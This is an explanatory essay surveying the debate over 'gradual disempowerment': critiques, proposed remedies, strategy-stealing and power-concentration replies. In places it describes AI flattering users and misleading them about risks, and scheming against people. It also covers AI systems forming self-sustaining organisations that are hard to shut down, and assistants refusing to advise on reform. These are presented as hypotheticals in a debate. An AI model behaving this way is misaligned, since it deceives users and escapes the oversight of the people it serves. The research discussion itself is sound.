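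Owning shares might make people less dependent on the state. A government can cut a payment in its next budget, but it would have to expropriate shares, which is harder to do quietly. Shares would still depend on courts that enforce property rights, so their owners would still rely on the state for much of their protection. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho compare basic income with many other proposals for universal redistribution, setting aside how the state would raise the money.

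### The objection that people would fight back

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and his co-authors, like Kasirzadeh, leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He calls their scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified". The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, such as wealth buying political power, but none that would slow or reverse it. Jedlička concludes that a smooth, weakly opposed decline is unlikely, though he doesn't rule out disempowerment, and that the future could unfold in many more ways than these accounts allow.

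He describes several ways those branches could come about. People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is accurate. If a company lays off staff after a bad business decision and the public blames AI, people are just as angry at AI as if it had caused the layoffs. Organisers can turn this anger into a movement, and many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or autonomy.

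Countries would also diverge. Jedlička thinks the European Union's social protections could soften the shock of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment more tightly than the American government does. Some people who grow up with AI carers may become attached to them and defend them politically, while others may resent being watched and told what to do by a machine.

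His term "social singularity" refers to a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. Their response has to be strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, deployed or governed, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify. It could come before the technology does, and might even prevent it.

The 2025 paper partly addresses this. Jedlička acknowledges that it briefly mentions revolt and assumes automated security forces would contain one. Duvenaud gives conflict a much larger role in his prediction that governments will restrict protest. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital in 2022 to oppose a vaccine rule and honked there for weeks. In an automated economy, he said, nobody would have a big truck to protest with.

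Jedlička's historical examples also fit the idea of implicit alignment fairly well. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime. Troops put down the movement, and the machines stayed. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed scripts, and the writers could refuse to supply them. If resistance succeeds mainly when the people resisting are hard to replace, it should become less effective as AI improves.

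The paper's answer is much weaker on timing. People still staff armies, run ministries and do most of the work, so a backlash today would have the leverage that Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose later. Duvenaud describes a race between people's declining influence and society's growing ability to coordinate, and he doesn't know which will win. If enough people believe the warning early, they could act on it and prevent what it predicts.

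Differences between countries are also a problem for the paper's argument. "Gradual Disempowerment" warns of a global and permanent loss of human control, which would require countries where people stay in charge to eventually copy the others or lose to them. Competition might cause this, but the paper doesn't establish how strong it would have to be.

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades. He also doesn't offer a complete model of when a backlash would come or who would win. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it casts less doubt on where the decline would end.

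### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They propose four lines of work: measuring how much influence people have, strengthening it, limiting AI's influence, and aligning whole systems with human interests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measurements such as AI's share of GDP, tracked separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts currently count an AI system's earnings as income of the company that runs it, so they wouldn't distinguish an economy that people direct through AI from one that mostly runs without people.

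Deger Turan, another of the paper's authors and the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that disempowerment is hard to measure. A sharp fall in sexually transmitted diseases might reflect better public health, or it might mean that people had become too isolated to have relationships. People would also have the most reason to manipulate the measures that matter most. If a law guaranteed humans 10% of GDP, hybrids of humans and AI would campaign to be counted as human, and the statistic could look healthy while ordinary people got very little. And, like a turkey that the farmer feeds every day, people might do well on every measure until shortly before they lost control.

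Limits on AI's influence could take effect sooner. A government could require a human to make certain critical decisions, forbid AI systems to own assets, or tax AI revenue and spend the money on keeping people involved in important sectors. But Kulveit and his co-authors regard such rules as stopgaps, because they give up some of what AI could provide. As AI improves, that loss grows, and so does what a company or country gains by evading the rules. A bank that must have a human approve every loan can hire someone to approve them without review. A company can also move to a country with looser rules, so the limits would need international agreement, and governments that rely on AI for their security would be reluctant to sign.

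In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz argues that holding back AI systems throughout society would take more restrictive and more widespread intervention than preventing their development. Taxes have another drawback, as the basic-income case shows, because the more of its budget a government raises from AI, the less it can afford to restrict AI.

Strengthening people's influence avoids some of these drawbacks because it doesn't require anyone to give up a useful technology. The proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI representatives for individuals, better forecasting, and a requirement that people be able to understand any laws and scientific results AI systems produce. A legislature that could find out within days what an informed public thought of a new rule would govern better and be more democratic, so competition might help the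 idea spread.

Duvenaud favours developing better ways to make and enforce agreements, though speeding up this work could also do harm. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems will find such tools easier to use than humans will. He expects that every month somebody will try to set up an AI with a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money. If such systems could make reliable agreements among themselves, they might form self-sustaining organisations that were hard to shut down.

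The last line of work is the most ambitious, because it tries to change the incentives of companies, markets and governments. If it succeeded, people would not have to win the same fight again each time AI improved. It is also the least developed, and the 2025 paper mostly calls for research into how large systems of humans and AI could stay aligned with the people in them.

### Full-stack alignment

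Duvenaud later co-wrote a more detailed proposal along these lines, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which aims to align AI systems and institutions, at the same time, with what people value. The "stack" runs from a single user through the platform and the company to markets and governments. Kasirzadeh is another co-author, and the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes a group of more than thirty researchers.

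They think institutions go wrong partly because information about what people value gets lost as it moves up through each level. For example, a user may want meaningful connection with friends. The recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Every level above the user can meet its target even if the user remains lonely.

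Edelman and colleagues blame two common ways of representing values. Economists and AI developers often use preferences, which rank options without recording the reasons. Preferences don't show whether a person who puts their career before their relationships is ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and they don't distinguish an addict's choice from anyone else's. The other way is plain text, as in the constitutions that companies write for their models. Text can express anything, but a rule such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Text can also include political slogans, which may reflect a person's allegiances more than what they care about.

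Instead, they want "thick models of value", which constrain what counts as a value and record how it relates to other values, without deciding which values are right. They compare this to a grammar, which determines how people can build a sentence but not what they say with it.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had already tried one such method, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed people about what they would pay attention to in hard cases, such as choosing how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One kind of participant started from "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection cared about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser in that situation. An algorithm used the resulting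 network of judgments to pick out the values the group considered wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging on a subject as divisive as abortion. But the participants were not deciding a law or dividing a budget, and people might go back to slogans if they had something to gain.

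For the economy, Edelman and colleagues propose AI-run market intermediaries to bargain for large groups of consumers. A gym now earns its fee whether or not its members turn up, but an intermediary would pay it according to how much healthier and more energetic they became, by their own standards. It could pay the maker of an AI assistant according to whether users' lives improved, so the company would lose money by making the product addictive. Another option is to tax activities that do little for people, such as some financial speculation, more heavily than those that help them.

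Intermediaries would change companies' incentives, which most of the other remedies do not attempt. But their bargaining power would still come from their members' money, so if the members lived on a basic income, a government that cut the payments would weaken the intermediaries too. The proposal also depends on a measure of human flourishing that companies cannot game, which the paper lists as an open question. Its comparison of the three approaches describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

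The proposal for government addresses the speed of AI. In one of the paper's examples, a powerful company uses AI to secure permits for an infrastructure project that displaces large numbers of people before they can respond democratically. The researchers suggest AI representatives that would draw on a structured record of the public's values, negotiate limits on the project in real time, and give reasons that people could audit afterwards. They think countries that rely on human decision-making alone may struggle to compete.

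These representatives would have to work out what the public would want in situations it had never been asked about. Edelman and colleagues leave open how the representatives could stay legitimate while acting too fast for humans to oversee them in real time. Citizens could still object afterward, but the government would have to change course only if it had some other reason to listen.

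## The reply that AI serving each person would be enough

Many technical alignment researchers object that people wouldn't need new institutions to stay in control if each of them had an AI that reliably served them. Ryan Greenblatt, the critic Duvenaud was pleased to have found, is an alignment researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. He made this case in the online discussion of the 2025 paper. He doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers solve single-single alignment (getting one AI to serve one person) with a low alignment tax, meaning little extra expense or loss of performance.

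He claims that if AI systems do what their users want, some humans will still be in charge at the end, but not that such a world would be safe or fair. He worries that a small group could use AI to seize power, and he finds it fairly plausible that conflict during the transition would kill more than half of all people.

### Asking an AI what will happen

Greenblatt's basic argument is that before changing how a company or government was run, those in charge would ask AI systems what the change would lead to, and would choose something else if the answer was that people would lose control. Neither shareholders nor voters gain anything from ending up dead or powerless. A board that put an AI in charge of the firm, with a mission statement and no way to overrule it, would be making what he calls a "crazily disempowering move", and he expects nearly everyone to be too savvy for that. If a few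 organisations slipped out of human control anyway, other people's AI advisers would notice, and the courts could deal with them. Even if that failed, the runaway organisations would have only part of the world's resources.

The argument requires only that each powerful person wants to stay powerful, not that people are altruistic or cooperate. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that such people would ask for no advice at all before the organisations they run had deluded them.

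Kulveit replied that this overestimates how much powerful people direct their institutions even today. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister has some personal aims but largely serves the logic of the institution, such as the growth of the company or the power of the state. In exchange, the leader gets money, status and a share of the power. Most of this bargaining is subconscious, so leaders sincerely believe in what they are doing. Such a chief executive might ask a perfectly aligned AI how to make the company grow without ever asking whether its growth still benefited anyone.

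OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had that leverage because the company needed them. The episode supports Kulveit's view that the people nominally in charge of an institution may not be able to steer it, but it doesn't show that an institution can run against the wishes of everyone in it.

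Kulveit also doubts that anyone is building the adviser Greenblatt has in mind. Companies and states develop and deploy most AI, and he has the impression that none of them seriously aims to align it to individual users. He imagines asking one of their systems about gradual disempowerment. It politely confirms that society is heading that way and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

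Duvenaud raised a similar concern with 80,000 Hours. He said everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help terrorists build bombs, but a government could also stop it from helping people organise an effective protest. He thinks everyone outside the government may end up with "hobbled civilian versions" of AI.

This doesn't refute Greenblatt, because his argument assumes that people have AI aligned to them, and a hobbled assistant isn't. But it does mean that for his assumption to hold, researchers would have to solve the technical problem, and governments and companies would have to let people use the result.

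### Advice for people who don't want it

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was torn about Greenblatt's argument. On the optimistic side, he agreed that someone who hears from an AI that something bad is coming will ask what to do about it. On the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom that those people lack.

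The difficulty is that people want contradictory things. Someone may want their grandchildren to live in a free country and also want never to think about politics. An AI that respects the second wish is doing what its user asked, even if the grandchildren lose their freedom as a result. Byrnes therefore thinks that a person ending up miserable or dead does not prove their AI was misaligned, and he suspects Paul Christiano of assuming that it does. An AI could also sway a person's choice by making one consequence more vivid than another, so it may be unclear what the person's preferences were.

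Developers could train AI to give more weight to the preferences people endorse on reflection. Byrnes thinks that would be good, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, and people who are not yet wise would still decide which AI to build and use. An AI meant to make its users wiser would also change their minds by design, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in control. Kulveit shares the concern, and thinks a powerful AI extrapolating from someone's conflicting values could reach almost any conclusion. But he concedes that existing models already do a lot of this extrapolation, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

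How much unwise people matter depends on the problem. Another participant in the discussion argued that if only 1% of people listened to their AI advisers, human influence over the long-term future might fall a hundredfold but would then stop falling, because the people who listened would keep their share. This argument doesn't apply to problems that need nearly everyone to cooperate. For example, a race would continue if half the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate a treaty to end it and the other half thought the idea was stupid.

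### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea that listeners would keep their share comes from Christiano, who called it the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of a board. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and an extra piece never hurts in Hex.

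Christiano's version is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Suppose unaligned AI systems start with 1% of the world's resources and people have the other 99%. If people form 99 groups of equal size, each with AI as capable as the unaligned systems, then each group should on average gain as much influence as those systems. People would keep about 99% of the influence, without needing to understand how their AI secured it. If the best investment is a robot factory, an aligned AI can also buy shares in robot factories and let its owner decide how to spend the profits.

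Christiano discussed several ways the assumption could fail. One is that people care about things other than their influence over the future. If unaligned systems hold 1% of all wealth and invest all of it, while people invest only a tenth of their 99%, the systems account for about 9% of all investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, but that is true only if people's wealth then grows as fast as the systems' wealth. If people kept spending most of their returns, their share would keep shrinking.

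Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, had made related arguments in 2021. They were responding to Andrew Critch's scenario in which automated companies trade with one another until they use up resources that people need to live. Kosoy said the AI systems in it are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't do what their own users and owners want. Christiano argued that if every firm served its shareholders, the AI systems running those firms would notice that things were going badly for humans and coordinate to prevent it.

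Greenblatt cited both replies. Kulveit objected that Kosoy was answering a somewhat different argument. The 2025 paper is about AI that faithfully serves a company or a state, and Kulveit thinks these institutions are much less aligned with people than they appear.

### Whether staying in charge costs anything

Strategy stealing works only if people can compete without giving up control. David Krueger, another of the 2025 paper's authors, thinks they can't. He argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let people make an informed decision is committing suicide. He agrees with the paper that leaders who insist on human control will be replaced, and added that their successors may feel powerful even as they hand more and more decisions to AI.

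Krueger offered a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI, A and B, compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The humans in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in B say the same, but add that they must stay in charge. He predicts that A survives but its humans are no longer in power.

Greenblatt questioned whether only one team could survive, but he argued that B could do well even under that rule. If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything A's does and let B's humans decide how to use the resources in the long term. The only extra thing B must do is keep its humans alive, so it has almost a 50% chance of winning.

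He then worked out what happens if alignment isn't solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that B spends one month on safety work with a 50% chance of success. To win with aligned AI, B must start more than a month ahead, which has a 2/6 chance, and the safety work must succeed, so its overall chance is 2/6 × 1/2, or 1/6. That is a third of what it was, but this reduction happens only once, and the other cases are ordinary failures of alignment.

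Greenblatt concluded that he and Krueger disagree mainly about whether the alignment tax is a one-time loss or continues forever. If staying in charge reduces B's power by a tenth once, B stays at 90% of A's strength. If it reduces B's power by 1% every week, B falls to 59% of A's strength after one year and 7% after five.

Krueger had two reasons to expect a lasting tax. First, an aligned AI still has to be checked, and he expects high-quality checks to remain extremely expensive, so competitors who skip them will always be faster. Second, an aligned AI could truthfully tell its user that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user afraid of losing might accept. If the user accepted ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%.

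The second reason is stronger, because the user loses control even though the AI does what the user wants. But it holds only if rivals are so close that refusing means defeat. A country or company with a comfortable lead could wait for better odds.

Greenblatt also argued that keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP today and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant replied that food is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as people do now takes closer to all of today's GDP. That would still be affordable if the economy grew a hundredfold. Greenblatt accepted that most people might lose their jobs and said the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He claimed only that the people who kept control could support everyone else without falling behind.

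### AI as part of its user

In alignment research, a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review of the 2025 paper used the word in a stronger sense, for an AI that works as an extension of its user and has no separate agenda. The commenter compared such an AI to prosthetic legs, which the wearer directs at every step, and contrasted it with a sedan chair, whose passenger can only give the carriers instructions.

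The commenter argued that if AI worked like this, it would prevent gradual disempowerment directly, because using it would make people more capable instead of creating independent agents that could replace them. The commenter admitted that corrigibility is still a concept, far from a technical plan. Greenblatt agreed with the argument but pointed out that Duvenaud and his co-authors on the 2025 paper would not.

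Corrigibility would help most with the problem in Krueger's model, since a person whose thinking had sped up would not slow the team down. It would help less with Kulveit's concern, because the user could be a ministry or a corporation. It also would not stop enhanced people from racing against each other.

### Greenblatt's remedies

In May 2025 Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half writing *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, which describes what he would do if he were mainly worried about gradual disempowerment. The "intelligence curse" is a related idea, named after the resource curse, that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else once AI does the work. Greenblatt thinks the problem would be mostly solved if people had aligned AI representatives that helped them use the power they have now.

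Greenblatt's first proposal is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to give other firms enough access to their models to retrain them and align them differently, which takes much more than the ability to write prompts. To prevent tampering, the companies might have to give copies of their models to secure third parties that would provide this access. Many firms could then compete to offer the version that served its users best, while the original developer still earned money from the underlying model. Greenblatt compares this to Chromium, which several companies have used to build competing web browsers. Safeguards would still have to block uses such as making bioweapons, but developers couldn't use their terms of service to control what people did more generally.

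The second proposal is to give every person an AI representative. It would invest their money as well as anyone else's AI could, and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. It would also tell them when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they asked it not to. This partly answers Byrnes, although the people who most need the warnings might be the first to turn them off.

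Third, Greenblatt wants transparency rules, demonstrations and frequent releases of new models to show the public what AI can do, so that people can negotiate while they still have power. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between a citizen's AI and the systems labs use internally. He suspects progress will be too fast for this to work very well.

He would put less effort into several popular ideas. Companies already have huge incentives to make people using AI more productive, so he doubts that more work on this would help much. Open-source models would struggle to compete with the big companies' systems, and releasing very capable ones could be dangerous. He supports redistributing wealth and protecting democracy, but thinks they are probably less useful to work on now. He considers civilizational alignment, Duvenaud's main subject, relatively hard, and would leave it for aligned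 AI advisers to study when people need the answers.

Mowshowitz thinks this last idea could work, although he wouldn't want it to be the main plan. Asking AI to solve alignment is risky because that AI can't yet be trusted, whereas an AI asked to prevent gradual disempowerment would already be aligned. He mainly worries that society might do something irreversible first, such as making AGI generally available, which could greatly reduce people's options. This conflicts with Greenblatt's wish to give everyone good AI early. Another difficulty is that AI may not become good at everything at once. Companies have strong reasons to build systems that excel at profitable work, and those systems could still be poor at redesigning institutions, where there is less to learn from and results take years.

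### Who else would have a representative

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that the representatives would arrive too late. As long as AI takes skill to use, a corporation's legal team will get more out of it than a worker with no expertise and little time. By the time it takes no skill, it will also be able to do the worker's job. The commenter asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots had completely outclassed and who had nothing left to bargain with. Somebody would also have to pay for the computing power and make sure every representative was loyal to its user. A government could change what the representatives do by rewriting the law, since it could reasonably require them to put obeying the law first.

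Someone else replied that powerful people are not a single group. They lobby against one another and need allies, so ordinary people with capable AI might be worth courting. This is a fair point about the present, when ordinary people still have votes and many also have savings and jobs. But an AI representative can only make good use of what its client already has, so it would do much more for a homeowner with a pension than for someone who had only their labour to sell.

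Kulveit gave a more general answer in June 2025, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He argued that personal representatives would help at the margin, but that people are not the only agents in the world, and corporations and states would get AI representatives too. For illustration, he supposed that individuals now account for 60% of the world's agency, corporations for 20% and states for 20%.

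He expects institutions to gain more from this than people will. A company can replace its staff one at a time with software and still be the same company, so he would bet it is easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person. A corporation's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while personal representatives would serve millions of people who want different things. With his numbers, if AI made individuals five times as effective and institutions ten times, the individuals' share would fall from 60% to 43%.

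Greenblatt could answer that institutions have owners or voters, whose representatives would tell them how to take back control. The dispute then returns to whether the people nominally in charge of an institution can direct it.

### Whether cooperation gets easier as everyone gets smarter

Duvenaud was more sympathetic to Greenblatt's objection than his co-authors were. He agreed that solving alignment might be enough, and he told 80,000 Hours that good advice from aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope. His main doubt concerns multipolar traps, situations in which each competitor's best move leaves all of them worse off. He told Greenblatt that people may be fine if it is easy to coordinate a way out of such traps, but that if it is hard, they could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

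Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours the example of the First World War. People could see it coming, but their efforts to prevent it contributed to the problem. A more ordinary example is that companies become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone involved knows this happens. Duvenaud thinks things would go very well if everybody received a much better AI on the same day, asked it what to do for the good of humanity, and did it. But he expects AI to spread gradually, roughly in line with how much power people already have, and he expects competition to keep most of them focused on their own interests.

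Duvenaud thinks the question is whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and he says he isn't certain. He described several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding commitments first. A government that has irrevocably promised to reject anything less than 70% of a disputed territory puts pressure on its rival to accept 30%, and if both make that promise, no deal is possible. Governments with weaker diplomats might also refuse a complicated agreement to share power for fear it would eventually disempower them.

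Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them. The advocates can see that companies and governments want the land, but they can't always earn as much as humans who work for themselves, so they become a small and fairly powerless constituency. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. He told 80,000 Hours that a unified city government could decide to protect the forest, but that without one, somebody living next to the monkeys will always want a little more land. He therefore thinks that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a badly designed world order could be permanent.

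The monkey analogy shows how good representation can fail, but it assumes much of what Greenblatt disputes. In it, the advocates are worse at making money than the humans around them because they have clients to look after. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they could invest as well as anyone else and give the monkeys the proceeds.

History suggests that better technology can make cooperation easier or harder. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and each could count the other's silos by satellite. Both then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, which satellites couldn't count. On climate change, governments have had detailed scientific advice for decades and still haven't done enough. But a sceptic in the discussion of the 2025 paper asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination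 is so hard.

A repeated game can make the question more precise. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose two states decide every year whether to hold back from an arms race. If both hold back, each gets 3 a year. A state that cheats gets 4 that year, but its rival then stops cooperating, and it gets 1 every year afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this year. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

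3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Restraint can therefore last if both states care about next year at least a third as much as this year.

If the cheater wins a lasting lead worth 3.5 a year, cheating yields 4 instead of 3 in the first year and 3.5 instead of 3 in every later year. No amount of patience then makes restraint worthwhile, and better advice wouldn't help, since an honest adviser would have to tell its government to cheat.

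AI advisers could change several of the other numbers:

| Change to the game | Weight on next year needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| None: cheating pays 4 once, then 1 | 1/3 |
| Advisers catch cheating sooner, so it pays only 3.5 once, then 1 | 1/5 |
| Advisers help the cheater hide for two years, so it pays 4 twice, then 1 | About 0.58 |
| Cheating wins a lasting lead: 4 once, then 3.5 | Impossible |
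| Cheating wins the same lead, but advisers negotiate a better deal, so restraint pays 3.6 | 0.8 |

Advisers could also change δ by showing leaders what would happen to their countries in the long run, though a leader who expects to lose office next year may still not care.

The lasting lead matters most, and it depends mainly on technology. If a state that is six months ahead in AI can use it to pull further ahead, cheating is worth much more than it was in the nuclear arms race, where both sides could destroy each other regardless of who had more missiles. Advisers could help by designing inspections that reveal cheating before the lead becomes permanent, or by finding a deal so generous that the lead isn't worth taking. Both are easier if the states trust the same AI to check compliance.

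Greenblatt's argument can hold even if states fail to cooperate, because people may still control the state that cheats and wins. He accepts that races could waste a great deal, in principle even enough to leave no human with significant power, but he doesn't see a plausible way for that to happen. A race would probably disempower everyone only if the winner, like Krueger's team A, won by giving up human control.

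## The reply that the real danger is power in a few hands

Tom Davidson and Fabien Roger think the pressures described in the 2025 paper are real, but they think some people would still be in charge without misaligned AI. Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* after spending a couple of days on the paper. Roger, an AI safety researcher, made his objections in the same online discussion as Greenblatt. Both think most people could lose their income and political influence, but that the likely result is power concentration, in which a small group gains control at everyone else's expense.

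Gradual disempowerment and rule by a small group might feel much the same to most people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a world in which almost nobody has a meaningful say in the decisions that shape their life. But a ruling group has members whom other people can watch, bargain with or stop from taking over.

### Why some people would stay in charge

Davidson first considers who would receive income once human wages disappear. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them, as venture capitalists do for their clients today. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could keep adding AI workers until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more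 than that, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax away more than half of it and give the money to people. He accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so economic power would become very concentrated.

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still decide what sells. Apps such as TikTok already exploit psychological weaknesses, but he expects the people they exploit to do visibly badly and lose status, and others to copy those who choose better.

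Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power, influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that Musk is still exceptionally productive, and that a habit that ruined him would not spread. The example supports both sides, because many of these accounts live on what Musk's platform pays them for posts, and he could stop the payments but hasn't.

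Another participant in the discussion compared AI writers to Voltaire. The French court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because none of its defenders were as witty. If AI made witty writing easy to produce, people who favoured human control might need only 1% of the AI systems producing content to hold their audience.

Davidson's main question about the state is how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power. He counts only dozens of such people and argues that they would have honest AI advisers, strong selfish reasons to stay in control and repeated chances to cooperate. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

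Kulveit doubts that formal power would keep translating into real power. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century, when the king had a lot of say in the taxes and could spend the money, but the king now has little more than his name on the agency. Kulveit thinks a government's AI would serve either the state as a whole or one person, such as the president. In the first case, he thinks officials would end up approving the AI's decisions automatically. The second would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals.

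The history of monarchy may support Davidson's argument. One commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. The English beheaded Charles I and the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British kings gave way knowing what could happen if they refused. In each case the power went to other people, so these examples don't show how every human could lose it.

### Davidson's strongest version of the thesis

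Davidson thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment. He guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If extreme power concentration had a 20% chance, for example, these scenarios would still have a 2% chance, which is high for something that could be permanent. One of the paper's authors similarly objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as plausible as the worst ones, and Davidson qualified his wording.

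He also tried to build the best case for the thesis. In his main scenario, AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. About twenty companies develop the most advanced models, several countries have their own, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them for customers. The most competitive AI systems spend some of their resources on their own worthless goals. People who profit from deploying them come to believe that this is fine and that they have no right to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Most users choose assistants that play down the danger, and they take warnings from everyone else as attacks on their status.

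Stopping this would take an agreement among hundreds of officials, executives and owners, many of whom despise one another's beliefs. Countries would also have to verify that each other's AI would keep its promises. One country's AI would need to inspect all of the training data and code behind a rival's system, but the rival wouldn't allow that until it had verified the inspecting AI. Eventually, people can compete only by deploying AI that diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends and leaves them the rest. Davidson finds it less plausible that everyone would die, because people would try much harder to prevent that than to prevent a wasted future.

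He then tried to make the scenario work with alignment solved. In his version, companies know how to build honest AI but sell flattering AI, because customers prefer it and honest models make the company look bad. They won't admit this even to themselves, so eventually their own staff and owners have no honest AI either. Governments also want systems that justify what they are already doing. A few people who care about the truth could still invest well and keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be less than 1%, and they would be outvoted on how to use the rest.

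Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty might carry over to other subjects. He also doubts that culture would change so radically, because big changes often happen as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. One of the paper's authors replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch, and said the authors expect the same to happen to almost everyone.

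His main scenario depends on misalignment, so it doesn't show that aligned AI could disempower everyone. Davidson therefore treats gradual disempowerment mostly as a useful way to think about misalignment and power concentration. He also objects to counting every decision handed to AI as a loss. He thinks that if AI were well aligned and more competent than people, keeping humans in charge of big decisions could be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old.

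### Roger's request for one concrete story

Roger named three conditions that he expects to hold and that would make complete disempowerment unlikely. Developers who try to stop their AI from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements would mostly succeed. No powerful society would give AI strong property rights before it was fairly confident that AI shared human values. And the people who could start a conflict that might destroy humanity would not think it was a good idea.

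Roger wasn't certain that even the first condition would hold. He saw perhaps a 20% chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them, and perhaps a 10% chance of serious lying without scheming. But if all three conditions held, owners and politicians would know what their AI was doing and could change it. If one failed, the result could be catastrophic in many ways besides gradual disempowerment, so he would rather work on the conditions directly.

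He asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible. The story had to end with AI systems colonising the stars in pursuit of values that no human endorses, while the remaining people slowly starve. One that left shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in control wouldn't count. He asked, for instance, what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods.

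Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, said he could picture serious disempowerment without any of the three conditions fully breaking down. He expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first. He also questioned how much owners know today. He has very little sense of what his own stocks are doing, and he thinks many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. Roger agreed, but said shareholders still get the profits and could probably pay to fill the world with happy lizards if they wanted to. He thought something else would have to go wrong for everyone to lose, and he couldn't see what.

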